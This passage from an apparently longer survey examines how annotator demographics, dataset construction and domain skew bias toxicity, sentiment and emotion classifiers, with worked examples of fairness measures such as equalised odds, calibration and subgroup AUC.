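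The search for weights is a bigger problem. It picked the two most extreme results on the same 500 clips used to report accuracy, so it would have found a gap even if the 16 groups had been random. With 15 ratings per clip, many of the groups would have had one rating or none, and weights that favour those groups produce erratic labels.

Comparisons of whole groups have a similar flaw. MulT matched women's labels 76.8% of the time and everyone else's 73.2%, but women supplied 73% of the ratings, about 11 per clip compared with four from everyone else. Suppose a clip's true average rating is 0.3, slightly positive, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2. The average of 11 ratings would be negative about 20% of the time, and the average of four about 31%. The larger group's labels would then look more accurate even if both groups saw every clip the same way.

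The measured shifts are also too small to easily explain such swings. If the clips' averages were spread evenly over the scale, a shift of 0.066 would change about 1% of them from negative to positive, and the 0.18-point difference between a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old would change about 3%. Those shares would be higher if many clips were close to neutral. Repeating the search with annotators randomly regrouped into groups of the same sizes would show how much of the swing remains when the groups are random.

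Ding and colleagues conclude that sentiment models work better for younger people. All three models did make larger errors for the over-30s when the measure included how far predictions were from the average rating, but they matched the over-30s' labels at least as accurately as the under-30s'. Nobody recorded who had labelled the training data, so the experiment can test whose labels the models match but not whether they learned any preference from their annotators.

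### The chain from labels to errors in dialect

The link between labels and unequal errors is best documented for African American English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two sets of tweets: about 25,000 that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017 and 100,000 from Founta and colleagues. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The more likely a tweet was to be in African American English, the more likely it was to be labeled "offensive" in the first set (correlation 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35).

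The researchers then trained a classifier on each set and compared false positive rates on tweets outside its training data. The comparison group is English tweets that the dialect model associates with white users.

| Training data | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta and colleagues | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

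The second classifier also labeled 30.5% of the abusive, hateful or spam tweets in white-aligned English as harmless, but only 4.2% of those in African American English. The pattern held on other tweets, where both classifiers labeled tweets in African American English offensive or abusive more than twice as often as those in white-aligned English. The gap was smaller on tweets by people who had reported their own race, where tweets by African Americans were about 1.5 times as likely to be labeled "offensive".

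For race, unlike gender and age, there is experimental evidence that what annotators know about an author changes their labels. Sap and colleagues had crowd-workers rate 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the text, some also saw its likely dialect, and others were asked to consider the author's likely race. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of African American English tweets as offensive to anyone was 0.55 with the text alone and 0.44 in both other groups. Mentioning race also reduced how often workers took offence themselves, from 0.33 to 0.25. Some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced, but even then the information changed the labels.

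*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of the five Twitter datasets it tested, so a quirk of one dataset is unlikely to explain the bias.

Sap and colleagues' argument depends partly on the assumption that tweets in one dialect are on average no more toxic than tweets in another. The way researchers collected the tweets could also create a correlation between dialect and toxicity labels. Davidson and colleagues searched for words from a list of hate speech terms, and 77% of the tweets they kept were labeled "offensive". Such a search can select unrepresentative tweets in any dialect. On the other hand, the false positive rates may understate the harm, because they are calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct.

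The dialect case also differs from the argument about majorities because Sap and colleagues did not show that Black annotators had objected to these labels and been outvoted. Three-quarters of the workers in their own experiment were white, and the result may simply mean that most annotators misjudged a dialect they didn't know well. If so, releasing every annotator's label would help little, because few of the labels would reflect knowledge of the dialect.

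### Stereotypes about target groups

Annotators' beliefs about the people a text mentions might reach a classifier in the same way. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues looked for signs of this at three stages in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023). In the first, 857 American adults rated how warm and how competent they considered eight groups, such as immigrants and women, then labeled 56 posts about those groups. For each extra point of competence they gave a group on an eight-point scale, they applied the hate speech label 3% more often to posts about it, so they seemed more alert to attacks on groups they respected.

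The relationship reversed in the next study, which used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab that 18 trained annotators had labelled. This time the researchers measured stereotypes by how closely each group's name was associated with words for competence or warmth in Wikipedia text. Posts about groups more strongly associated with competence were less likely to have a majority label of hate speech. The researchers suggest that training had made these annotators more sensitive to attacks on marginalised groups, or that these groups attracted more of the hatred on Gab.

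Classifiers trained on those posts flagged more harmless posts as hate speech when the posts were about groups less associated with warmth and competence in the Wikipedia text. All three types of classifier showed this pattern, but their results for missed hate speech varied.

Stereotypes are associated with the classifiers' errors, but these studies don't show that annotators' stereotypes cause them. The people whose stereotypes the researchers measured directly did not label the training data, and their labels leaned the opposite way from the majority labels used to train the classifiers. A classifier could also learn to flag a group's name simply because hateful posts mention it so often.

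### Language models as annotators

When a general language model labels text, its errors may not be traceable to the majority vote in any toxicity dataset. The model has learned from vast amounts of text and from people's ratings of its answers, and developers rarely say who the raters were.

The dialect gap also appears when large language models annotate text. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 messages in both standard American English and African American English and had 19 models judge them. Eighteen models labeled the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. All 19 were more likely to detect anger in those versions, by 15 points on average, though the difference was statistically significant for only nine. The models included GPT-5 and Claude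 Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced. Twenty constructed messages are a narrow sample, but because both versions have the same content, the test does not rely on Sap and colleagues' assumption about how toxic real tweets are.

Human ratings may still be one source of bias in language models. Developers train reward models on people's preferences between answers, then use the reward models to steer a language model. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American English texts. The reward models also favoured answers in mainstream English, even when the user had written in African American English. Language models that learn from such scores may later label training data for other models, so this preference could spread well beyond the original raters.

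The effect of gender varies by dataset. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* compared three models with human annotators on four labelling tasks. The probability that a model agreed with an annotator ranged only from 0.46 to 0.55 across groups and tasks, and disagreement among the humans predicted it far better than any demographic trait. The models agreed more with men than with women on the Wikipedia comments, but less on another toxicity dataset. Binns and colleagues' classifiers had also matched men better on Wikipedia comments, even when trained on women's labels. General language models show the same pattern, which suggests that the cause lies in the Wikipedia labels.

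An earlier study of models of the same generation, *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024), had similar findings. It pooled about 219,000 labels from five datasets of offensive or hateful language. The only demographic gap found in all five was that models matched Black annotators less well than white ones. Gender and ethnicity explained very little of whether a model and an annotator agreed. A statistical model with only these traits and the dataset scored 0.015 on a scale where 1 is a perfect explanation. Adding features such as the difficulty of the text raised the score to 0.213.

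Age has had less attention. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with those of POPQUORN's annotators, using a separate baseline for each annotator. On offensiveness, the distance between a model's rating and an annotator's grew by 0.01 points per year of the annotator's age, or 0.4 points over 40 years on a five-point scale. Gender made no significant difference. Because the distance has no direction, it doesn't show whether the models were more lenient or stricter than older people. The finding also comes from one dataset, and the effect did not appear for politeness.

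### Where the chain is only assumed

No study described here traces the effect of annotators' gender or age from their labels to a classifier's errors on comments by or about other people. Binns et al. and Al Kuwatly et al. knew who had labelled each comment, but they measured errors against annotators' opinions and did not compare authors or target groups. Sap et al. compared authors but could not trace the training labels to particular groups of annotators.

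A complete test would use the same texts, with equal numbers of labels per text from women and men or from older and younger people. Researchers would vary only each group's share of the vote, train a classifier on each version, and compare its errors on posts by and about those groups. Until then, it remains an inference that outvoting older people or women leads to worse treatment of posts by or about them. When two groups differ, a majority vote favours the larger one. The evidence that a classifier then adopts that group's view is an advantage of 1.6 points for age and almost none for gender.

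## Where the texts come from: social media and product reviews

A toxicity classifier could make more mistakes on some people's posts than on others', even if all annotators agreed on what counts as toxic, because its training texts came from particular people on a particular platform. Domain skew is a difference between a classifier's training texts and the texts it later judges. It has four parts: who writes, what they write about, how researchers picked the texts for labelling, and how often each label occurs.

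The gender mix of writers varies widely between sites. In the collections that *SocioProbe* (2022) draws on, men wrote 79% of the Reddit posts, 55% of the posts on the fitness site Fitocracy and 33% of the Facebook posts by public figures. Topics also vary with gender. *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance* (Hovy, 2015) found that on the review site Trustpilot, men most often reviewed sellers of computers and accessories, while women most often reviewed pet suppliers. Training data made up mostly of computer reviews would therefore contain fewer reviews by women and little of the vocabulary people use about pets.

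Researchers add to the skew when they search for texts to label. Because hate speech is rare, they often look for posts that contain known hate words. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) measured how much hate without those words such datasets contain. The dataset by Founta and colleagues, who combined a keyword search with random sampling, had about 10 hateful tweets without a listed word for every 100 with one. A dataset built only from listed words has no hateful posts without them, so a classifier cannot learn from it to recognise indirect hostility such as the "sweetheart" remark.

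### When toxic posts are ten times rarer

Collecting posts by searching for hate words also makes hate more common in the dataset than on the platform. As a result, most of the posts a classifier flags can be toxic in the dataset but harmless on the platform, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose it misses 20% of toxic posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 posts if 10% are toxic, as in the dataset, and if 1% are, as on the platform.

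| | Dataset | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmless posts | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Toxic posts flagged | 800 | 80 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 450 of 1,250 (36%) | 495 of 575 (86%) |

In general, if a share $\pi$ of posts is toxic and the classifier has a false positive rate $f$ and a false negative rate $m$, the share of its flags that are wrong is

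$$\frac{f(1-\pi)}{f(1-\pi) + (1-m)\pi}$$

To get back to 36% on the platform without missing more toxic posts, the classifier would have to cut its false positive rate from 5% to about 0.45%.

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) drew random samples from all tweets posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Publicly available detection models, including Perspective API, had an average precision of 9.4% on these tweets and 40% on academic datasets. Average precision summarises how many of a classifier's flags are correct across stricter and looser cut-offs.

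The rarity of hateful posts accounts for some of that drop, because random guessing gives an average precision equal to their share of all posts. The models also confused hateful tweets with merely offensive ones, such as "Stop spewing rubbish, fool". Offensive tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones and made up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in the average sample. The targets of hate also differed from those that academic datasets emphasise. In German, for instance, 66% of the hate was political. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that people would have to review the flagged tweets. They also tested two general language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, which mostly did worse than specially trained classifiers. Both were small, and newer models have since overtaken them, so we can infer little from their scores about the best models of 2026.

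### How Google made GoEmotions

GoEmotions shows all four parts of domain skew, and researchers still use it in late 2026 to study emotion in language models. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) collected labels for 58,009 English Reddit comments. Annotators could choose "neutral" or one or more of 27 emotions. Twelve are positive, such as admiration and relief, and eleven are negative, such as annoyance and grief. The other four (confusion, curiosity, realization and surprise) can be either. After pilot rounds, the researchers dropped emotions that annotators rarely chose or couldn't agree on, including boredom and calmness.

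The comments date from 2005 to January 2019 and come from subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) with at least 10,000 comments each. Demszky and colleagues removed adult forums and comments with strongly offensive words, but kept milder swearing because it helps a model learn negative emotions. They read comments that mentioned identity groups and removed those they considered offensive to a group. They kept only comments 3 to 30 words long, counting each punctuation mark as a word.

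GoEmotions used a pilot model, trained on 2,200 labelled comments, to predict the emotions in the rest of its Reddit comments. It excluded forums with too many neutral comments or too few of another kind, and limited how many comments expressed common emotions or came from popular forums. This left 315,000 comments from 482 forums, from which it drew a random sample. The filtering raised the average share of negative comments per forum from 19% to 27%. Even on Reddit, therefore, the mix of emotions differs from the one in a GoEmotions classifier's training data.

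Demszky and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users skew towards young men and its content towards offensive language. Their filters target offensive language and spread the comments over more forums, but none selects comments by the author's age or gender. The paper ends with a disclaimer that the dataset "is not representative of global diversity".

The 82 annotators were all native English speakers from India. Three of them judged each comment, and two more joined if the first three chose no emotion in common. They had to identify the writer's emotion without knowing who wrote the comment or in which forum it appeared. To justify this choice of annotators, the paper cites research in which Indian and American English speakers judged emotions along largely the same dimensions. However, that research was about tone of voice, and Reddit comments are full of written slang and references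 to American life.

Agreement varied greatly by emotion. The table gives Cohen's kappa for two annotators of the same comment and the F1 score of the classifier Demszky and colleagues trained.

| Emotion | Agreement (kappa) | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Love | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Amusement | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Fear | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Sadness | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Anger | 0.31 | 0.47 |
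| Annoyance | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Nervousness | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Grief | 0.10 | 0.00 |

People and the classifier both did best when a word made the emotion obvious, such as "thanks" for gratitude or "lol" for amusement. The classifier also had very few examples of some emotions. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) counts 36,308 training comments with exactly one label, of which 12,823 are neutral and 39 express grief. Using GoEmotions to find bereaved or anxious users means relying on its weakest labels.

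Many of the labels may also be wrong. Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, asked its own annotators whether the labels of 1,000 random comments were reasonably accurate, and counted strong errors in 308 (The Next Web, 2022). Surge AI had a commercial interest in finding errors, and its annotators were also guessing what strangers felt, so the 31% probably includes some differences of interpretation. But one of the company's examples, a negative label on an exultant "let's go" with a swear word in it, is hard to defend as a different interpretation.

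Correcting such labels may help less than expected. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) used a language model to help revise suspicious training labels, and their emotion classifiers did not consistently improve. But if the test labels contain the same kinds of error, a classifier trained on better labels will not necessarily score higher.

### Star ratings as sentiment labels

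Labels are cheaper to get from online shops and review sites, because reviewers rate what they bought. The reviewer provides the label, so no annotator has to guess the opinion or risks being outvoted. Hovy treated one star as negative, three as neutral and five as positive, and *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds* (2023) did the same. Leaving out two-star and four-star reviews removes many borderline cases, which makes the task easier than it would be on a live site.

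A rating sums up the whole purchase, while the text may cover only part of it. For example, a son might give his mother's tablet four stars for its price and quick delivery but mention neither in his review. Three stars can mean indifference or a mix of strong praise and strong complaints. Groups may also use the scale differently. Hovy found that women gave slightly more positive ratings than men, and people over 45 gave more positive ratings than people under 35. We can't tell from the stars alone whether those reviewers were more satisfied or more generous.

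A star rating also doesn't identify the reviewer's emotion. Annotators of PRDECT-ID, a dataset of 5,400 Indonesian reviews from the shopping site Tokopedia, labelled each review with one of five emotions. Sutoyo, Achmad and colleagues (2022) report in *PRDECT-ID* that love usually came with five stars and happiness with four or five, but anger, sadness and fear all occurred in reviews with one or two. A seller therefore can't tell from a low rating whether a customer is angry or disappointed.

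The emotion labels in PRDECT-ID also have meanings specific to shopping. A clinical psychologist wrote the criteria, which count warnings to other buyers and doubts about the seller as fear. The example given is advice to film yourself opening the parcel and test the device right away. An emotion classifier trained on Reddit would be unlikely to label that advice as fear.

Sutoyo and colleagues aimed for 40 reviews of each emotion in each product category and tried to avoid four-star reviews, which usually expressed mixed feelings. The mix of emotions therefore doesn't represent Tokopedia's customers. Each of the three annotators worked on different product categories, so if complaints about cameras are labeled angrier than complaints about clothes, the difference could come from the annotators. The annotators reviewed one another's work, but Sutoyo and colleagues report no agreement figure.

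Later users do not always notice problems in such a dataset. *Sentiment and Emotion Classification of Indonesian E-Commerce Reviews via Multi-Task BiLSTM* (2026) counts 1,326 reviews expressing love, compared with 809 in the original paper. Its love and happiness reviews total 3,097, but it counts only 2,578 positive reviews.

Some datasets derive sentiment labels from emotion labels. *A comprehensive dataset for sentiment and emotion classification from Bangladesh e-commerce reviews* (Rashid, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) sorts reviews into five emotions and counts happiness and love as positive and the rest as negative. A classifier trained on these labels cannot learn that a customer may fear for a parcel's safety and still be pleased with the shop.

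### What review datasets record about people

To test whether a sentiment classifier works equally well for women and men, or for younger and older people, researchers need to know who wrote the reviews, but this information is scarce. *The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews* (2020) had to infer the gender of Amazon reviewers from their user names. *Examining gender and cultural influences on customer emotions* (2025) reports that many online reviews lack comprehensive demographic information.

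Trustpilot is the main exception. *User review sites as a resource for large-scale sociolinguistic studies*, by Hovy, Johannsen and Søgaard, introduced a large collection of its reviews along with the reviewers' profiles. According to *You Are What You Write* (2022), the reviews date from 2008 to 2015. Users could state their year of birth and their gender, with only two options for gender. If someone left out their gender, the researchers guessed it from the first name when at least 95% of people with that name shared a gender.

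Even with guessed genders included, the Trustpilot data list a gender for only some users, from 47% in Germany to 87% in Denmark. They list an age for only 3% in France and 23% in Denmark. Reviewers who give their age may differ from those who don't, so the data are better evidence about gender than about age.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Known about authors | Known about annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
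| GoEmotions | Annotators' guesses | Only Reddit's general skew | Country and native language |
| PRDECT-ID | Annotators applying written criteria | No age or gender | That there were three |
| Trustpilot | Authors' own stars | Gender for many, age for few | No annotators |

No dataset in the table records the age and gender of both authors and annotators. PRDECT-ID records the seller's location, not the reviewer's.

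Hovy used the Trustpilot profiles to test whether sentiment classifiers improve when they take the reviewer's gender or age into account. Separate classifiers for women and men raised the average F1 score across five countries from 61.9 to 62.2 (out of 100). Separate classifiers for the two age groups raised it from 55.9 to 56.4. Hung, Lauscher and colleagues (2022), in *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?*, repeated the comparison with a pretrained language model. Extra training on unlabelled Trustpilot reviews raised its score from 67.0 to 68.0. Training it to predict reviewers' gender as well brought the score to 68.1 or 68.6, depending on the method. After further checks, they concluded that most of the improvement came from additional training on the language and on reviews, not from information about the reviewers.

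### Training on one kind of text and testing on another

Researchers can measure domain skew directly by training a classifier on one kind of text, testing it on another, and comparing it with one trained on the second kind. Three studies did this in both directions. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Domain Transfer in Low-Resource Sentiment Analysis* (Somani, Babare and colleagues, 2026) used film reviews and tweets in Marathi, an Indian language. *Mixed Feelings* (Rønningstad, Storset and colleagues, 2025) used Norwegian journalists' reviews and patients' comments on their healthcare. Öhman and Koufakou tested emotion classifiers on GoEmotions, BRIGHTER (a smaller social media dataset) and XED (film subtitles).

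The first two rows show accuracy and the others F1, all out of 100.

| Trained on | Tested on | Score | Score if trained on the tested kind | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Tweets | 66.5 | 78.8 | 12.3 |
| Tweets | Film reviews | 67.1 | 78.5 | 11.4 |
| Journalists' reviews | Patients' comments | 66.4 | 85.2 | 18.8 |
| Patients' comments | Journalists' reviews | 59.2 | 78.9 | 19.7 |
| GoEmotions | BRIGHTER | 25.3 | 70.2 | 44.9 |
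| BRIGHTER | GoEmotions | 11.5 | 56.9 | 45.4 |

In each pair, the drop was nearly the same in both directions. It was far larger for emotion classifiers than for sentiment classifiers, even though both emotion datasets in the table come from social media. The sentiment datasets in each pair shared a labelling scheme, while the emotion datasets had different lists of emotions and annotation rules, so part of the larger drop probably comes from differences in what the labels mean.

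Using texts from the same platform does not remove the skew. Somani and colleagues also used a separate set of political tweets. A classifier trained on those scored 8.9 points lower on general tweets than one trained on general tweets. On political tweets, the classifier trained on general tweets scored 14.5 points lower than the one trained on political tweets, a larger drop than between tweets and film reviews.

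*Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) found that the loss from switching platforms depended on the direction. A moral sentiment classifier trained on Twitter scored 0.772 on Twitter and 0.623 on Reddit, while one trained on Reddit scored only 0.015 lower on Twitter than on Reddit. But each comparison uses two different test sets, so the same pattern would appear if the Reddit texts were harder to classify, even if both classifiers transferred equally well.

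Hate speech classifiers also do poorly on unfamiliar platforms, partly because they rely too heavily on particular slurs or names of minorities, according to research summarised in *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025). Newer training data reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *PersonaHate* (2026) presents a classifier trained on synthetic posts that scored 89.8 on one hate speech benchmark and 70.9 on another. The benchmarks define hate differently, so the difference in scores could come from the texts or from the definitions.

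Prompting a general language model has not consistently given much better results on hate speech, according to earlier studies cited in *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), even though such a model is trained on text from many platforms and should depend less on any one of them. The paper instead trained a language model on instructions drawn from many hate speech datasets, and this model matched and often beat the best specialised classifiers.

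In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) trained small correction classifiers on tweets or film reviews and added them to two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, both very small by current standards. The corrections made the models more accurate at classifying the sentiment of 20,000 Amazon reviews. Corrections that used the models' internal representation of emotions were not consistently better than those that used only how strongly a model had favoured "positive" over "negative".

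### What more data from the target platform would repair

A wrong assumption about how often a label occurs is the cheapest problem to fix. If toxic posts make up a share $\pi$ of the training data but $\pi'$ of the platform, a classifier's estimate $p$ that a post is toxic should become $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If 10% of the training posts are toxic but only 1% of posts on the platform are, the last factor is 1/11, and a score of 0.5 falls to about 0.08. The correction assumes that toxic posts on the platform resemble those in the training data. It keeps the posts in the same order and changes only the score at which a post should be flagged.

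Öhman and Koufakou found that much of the mismatch between emotion datasets was of this kind. On the same 2,765 BRIGHTER texts, a classifier component trained on BRIGHTER detected fear in 71% and one trained on GoEmotions in 8%, but the two ranked the texts in much the same order (correlation 0.90). Across all pairs of datasets, adjusting for label frequencies alone halved the extra error in the probabilities, and an adjustment fitted to labelled target texts removed 72% of it. For film subtitles, about 50 labelled examples were nearly enough to fit this adjustment. Changing only the cut-off raised the F1 of a classifier trained on subtitles from 0.02 to 0.56 on BRIGHTER.

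Classifiers need more labelled examples to handle unfamiliar wording and topics. In the Norwegian study, the classifier trained on journalists' reviews correctly identified 39% of patients' negative comments and labelled 59% neutral. Neutral sentences made up 47% of its training data but 12% of the patients' comments, and the patients also wrote far more colloquially. Rønningstad and colleagues found that adding the reviews to the training data helped a great deal when they had 386 labelled patient sentences and still helped with 3,087, but no longer improved the result with all 6,175.

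Adding texts from another source can partly make up for a lack of texts from the target source. In the Marathi study, classifiers trained on one other kind of text scored an average of 12 points below those trained on the target kind. Training on two kinds reduced the gap to 6 points, but adding a third made almost no further difference on average. The combined training sets were also larger, so the improvement may not be due to variety alone.

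Target data is expensive to annotate when the label is rare. At the average rate in HateDay, 20,000 random tweets contain about 140 hateful ones, and finding them with three annotators per tweet takes 60,000 judgments. Researchers could save money by searching for hate words, but they would again miss hateful tweets that don't contain those words.

Collecting more texts will not settle what a label means. More star ratings, for example, would not separate anger from disappointment. For surprise, the component trained on subtitles and the one trained on BRIGHTER gave different results for which texts express it (correlation 0.33). "My eye is black, my head hurts, but I'm happy, I won" ranked near the top quarter for one and near the bottom for the other. When Öhman and Koufakou applied both to tweets from 2016 and 2017, one detected more surprise in the first collection and the other detected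 more in the second. Someone has to decide which definition suits the purpose and then collect labels that follow it.

If few older people use a platform, a larger sample of its posts will still include few by older people unless researchers seek them out. Even when a dataset has equal numbers of texts from two groups, a classifier may perform better on one group's texts. Hung and colleagues trained and tested on equal numbers of Trustpilot reviews by women and men, with one-, three- and five-star reviews equally common. Before any extra training on reviews, their model's average F1 for sentiment was 68.4 on women's reviews and 65.7 on men's, with higher scores on women's reviews in all five countries.

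## Measuring fairness with labels that may be biased

Hung and colleagues' sentiment classifier scored 2.7 F1 points higher on women's reviews than on men's. F1 combines missed cases with false alarms, so the gap doesn't show which error was more common for men. Fairness measures separate these errors and compare each one between groups. But they all need correct answers to check predictions against, and for toxicity, sentiment and emotion, those answers are usually annotators' labels.

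Many researchers don't make such comparisons. Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy reviewed 56 peer-reviewed studies of hate speech detection published between 2017 and 2025. According to a summary of their review, *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026), only 20 of the studies (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to report a fairness evaluation.

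### The main measures on one table

The counts below are invented and cover 2,000 comments, half of which mention women. The classifier scores each comment either 0.1 or 0.6 and flags those with a score of 0.6.

| Comments | Toxic, flagged | Toxic, not flagged | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention women | 180 | 70 | 120 | 630 |
| Don't mention women | 60 | 90 | 40 | 810 |

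The false positive rate is 120/750, or 16%, for comments that mention women and 40/850, or 4.7%, for the rest. This gap means that people who write harmless comments about women have a larger share of them removed. The false negative rate is 28% for comments that mention women and 60% for the rest. A gap in this rate means that more of the abuse in one group of comments goes undetected or, if the classifier detects distress, that a support service overlooks more people in one group. Equalised odds requires both rates to be the same in every group, and this classifier doesn't meet the requirement for either rate.

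The classifier passes a different test, calibration within groups, which requires a given score to correspond to the same probability of toxicity in each group. In both groups, 60% of the comments that score 0.6 are toxic, as are 10% of those that score 0.1. Without calibration, moderators who review everything above a certain score could find mostly real abuse in one group and mostly false alarms in the other.

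The two requirements conflict here because toxicity is more common among the comments that mention women (25%) than among the rest (15%). *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises research which found that a classifier that makes mistakes can't satisfy both when prevalence differs between groups. That research followed a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists found a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones, and critics of the report replied that the tool was calibrated.

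Toxicity data have the same problem. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2019) reports that 14.9% of the Civil Comments entries that mention an identity group are labelled toxic, compared with 6.8% of the others. Developers therefore have to choose between equal error rates and calibration. Error rates matter more if the classifier removes comments automatically, since they reflect what happens to people who did nothing wrong, while calibration matters more if moderators only use the scores to decide what to read.

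### Subgroup AUC

A toxicity classifier's error rates depend on the cut-off score for labelling a comment toxic, and different websites use different cut-offs. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) therefore bases its measures on the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, and random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

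They calculate it three times for each group, taking the toxic and the harmless comments either from the group or from all other comments, which they call the background. When there are only two possible scores and ties count as half, the formula is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + d - f}{2}$$

where $d$ is the share of the toxic comments with the higher score and $f$ the share of the harmless ones. The table applies it to the comments that mention women.

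| Measure | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | Value | Harm behind a low value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention women | Mention women | 0.78 | Both kinds of error within the group |
| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) | Others | Mention women | 0.62 | Silenced speech |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) | Mention women | Others | 0.84 | Missed abuse |

Subgroup AUC can hide a serious problem. In one of Borkan and colleagues' simulations, the classifier scored every comment about a group much too high. The subgroup AUC was still a perfect 1.0, because the comments within the group were ranked correctly, but the BPSN value fell to 0.76. Even when all three measures are close to 1, a badly chosen cut-off can produce unequal error rates, so these rates still need to be checked at the cut-off a website actually uses.

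### One classifier, three comparisons

If women and men each wrote half of the comments in every cell of the first table, the classifier would have a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 40% for both groups. Comparing these rates by author gender would show no disparity, even though the classifier flags harmless comments about women more than three times as often as other harmless comments.

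If women instead wrote 70% of the comments that mention women and 30% of the rest, the classifier would flag 12.3% of women's harmless comments and 7.8% of men's, even though it has no information about who wrote each comment. Over-flagging a topic is enough to produce a disparity between groups of authors if one group writes about that topic more.

The annotators can differ too. Suppose the labels in the table came from men, and women would call another 100 of the unflagged comments toxic. The classifier then agrees with men on 84% of the comments and with women on 79%. A developer who compared only authors would miss both this gap and the over-flagging.

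### Over-flagging of identity words

The best-known disparity between target groups came to light in Jigsaw's own early models, which gave sentences such as "I am a gay man" high toxicity scores. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced this to the Wikipedia training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In their test data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the share was similar in training, then about

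$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 58\%$$

of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. A classifier with few harmless examples can reduce its errors by treating the word itself as a warning sign, even if the annotators labelled every comment correctly.

Dixon and colleagues used 77,000 artificial sentences to measure the problem. They made these by inserting about 50 identity terms, including age words such as "elderly", into templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" and "I hate all …". They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen to contain the worst-affected terms. This reduced the differences in false positive rates between terms by 29%, while adding the same number of random passages increased them slightly. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed.

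They also distinguished bias in a model from unfairness in how it is used. Suppose a model scores comments containing the word "gay" too high. If a website deletes high-scoring comments, this bias makes the subject harder to discuss. If moderators instead read the highest-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones, comments with that word may appear sooner than others.

Borkan and colleagues later compared Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, which used this method. On template sentences, the BPSN value rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay". A value of 0.43 means that harmless sentences with "homosexual" usually scored above toxic sentences about other groups. For "female" and "male", the value was 1.0 in both versions. On real comments, the value improved mostly for short ones, which the added training data had targeted.

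It is less clear how far language models have the same fault. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave several models the same texts from seven safety benchmarks, including about 100 harmless and 100 toxic statements about groups of people, taken from the ToxiGen dataset. All six models in the table are older open models.

| Model | Harmless group statements flagged | Harmless texts flagged, all benchmarks | Toxic group statements missed |
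|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 1% | 10% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 15% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 19% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33% | 27% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 61% | 40% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 85% | 1% |

Llama and Mistral both flagged a sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. But Llama flagged nearly everything, so we can learn little about the effect of identity words from its 94%. Only Mistral did much worse on statements about groups than on harmless texts in general. Some errors also depend on the question's format. On another benchmark, Llama's false alarm rate fell from 97% to 33% when Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag".

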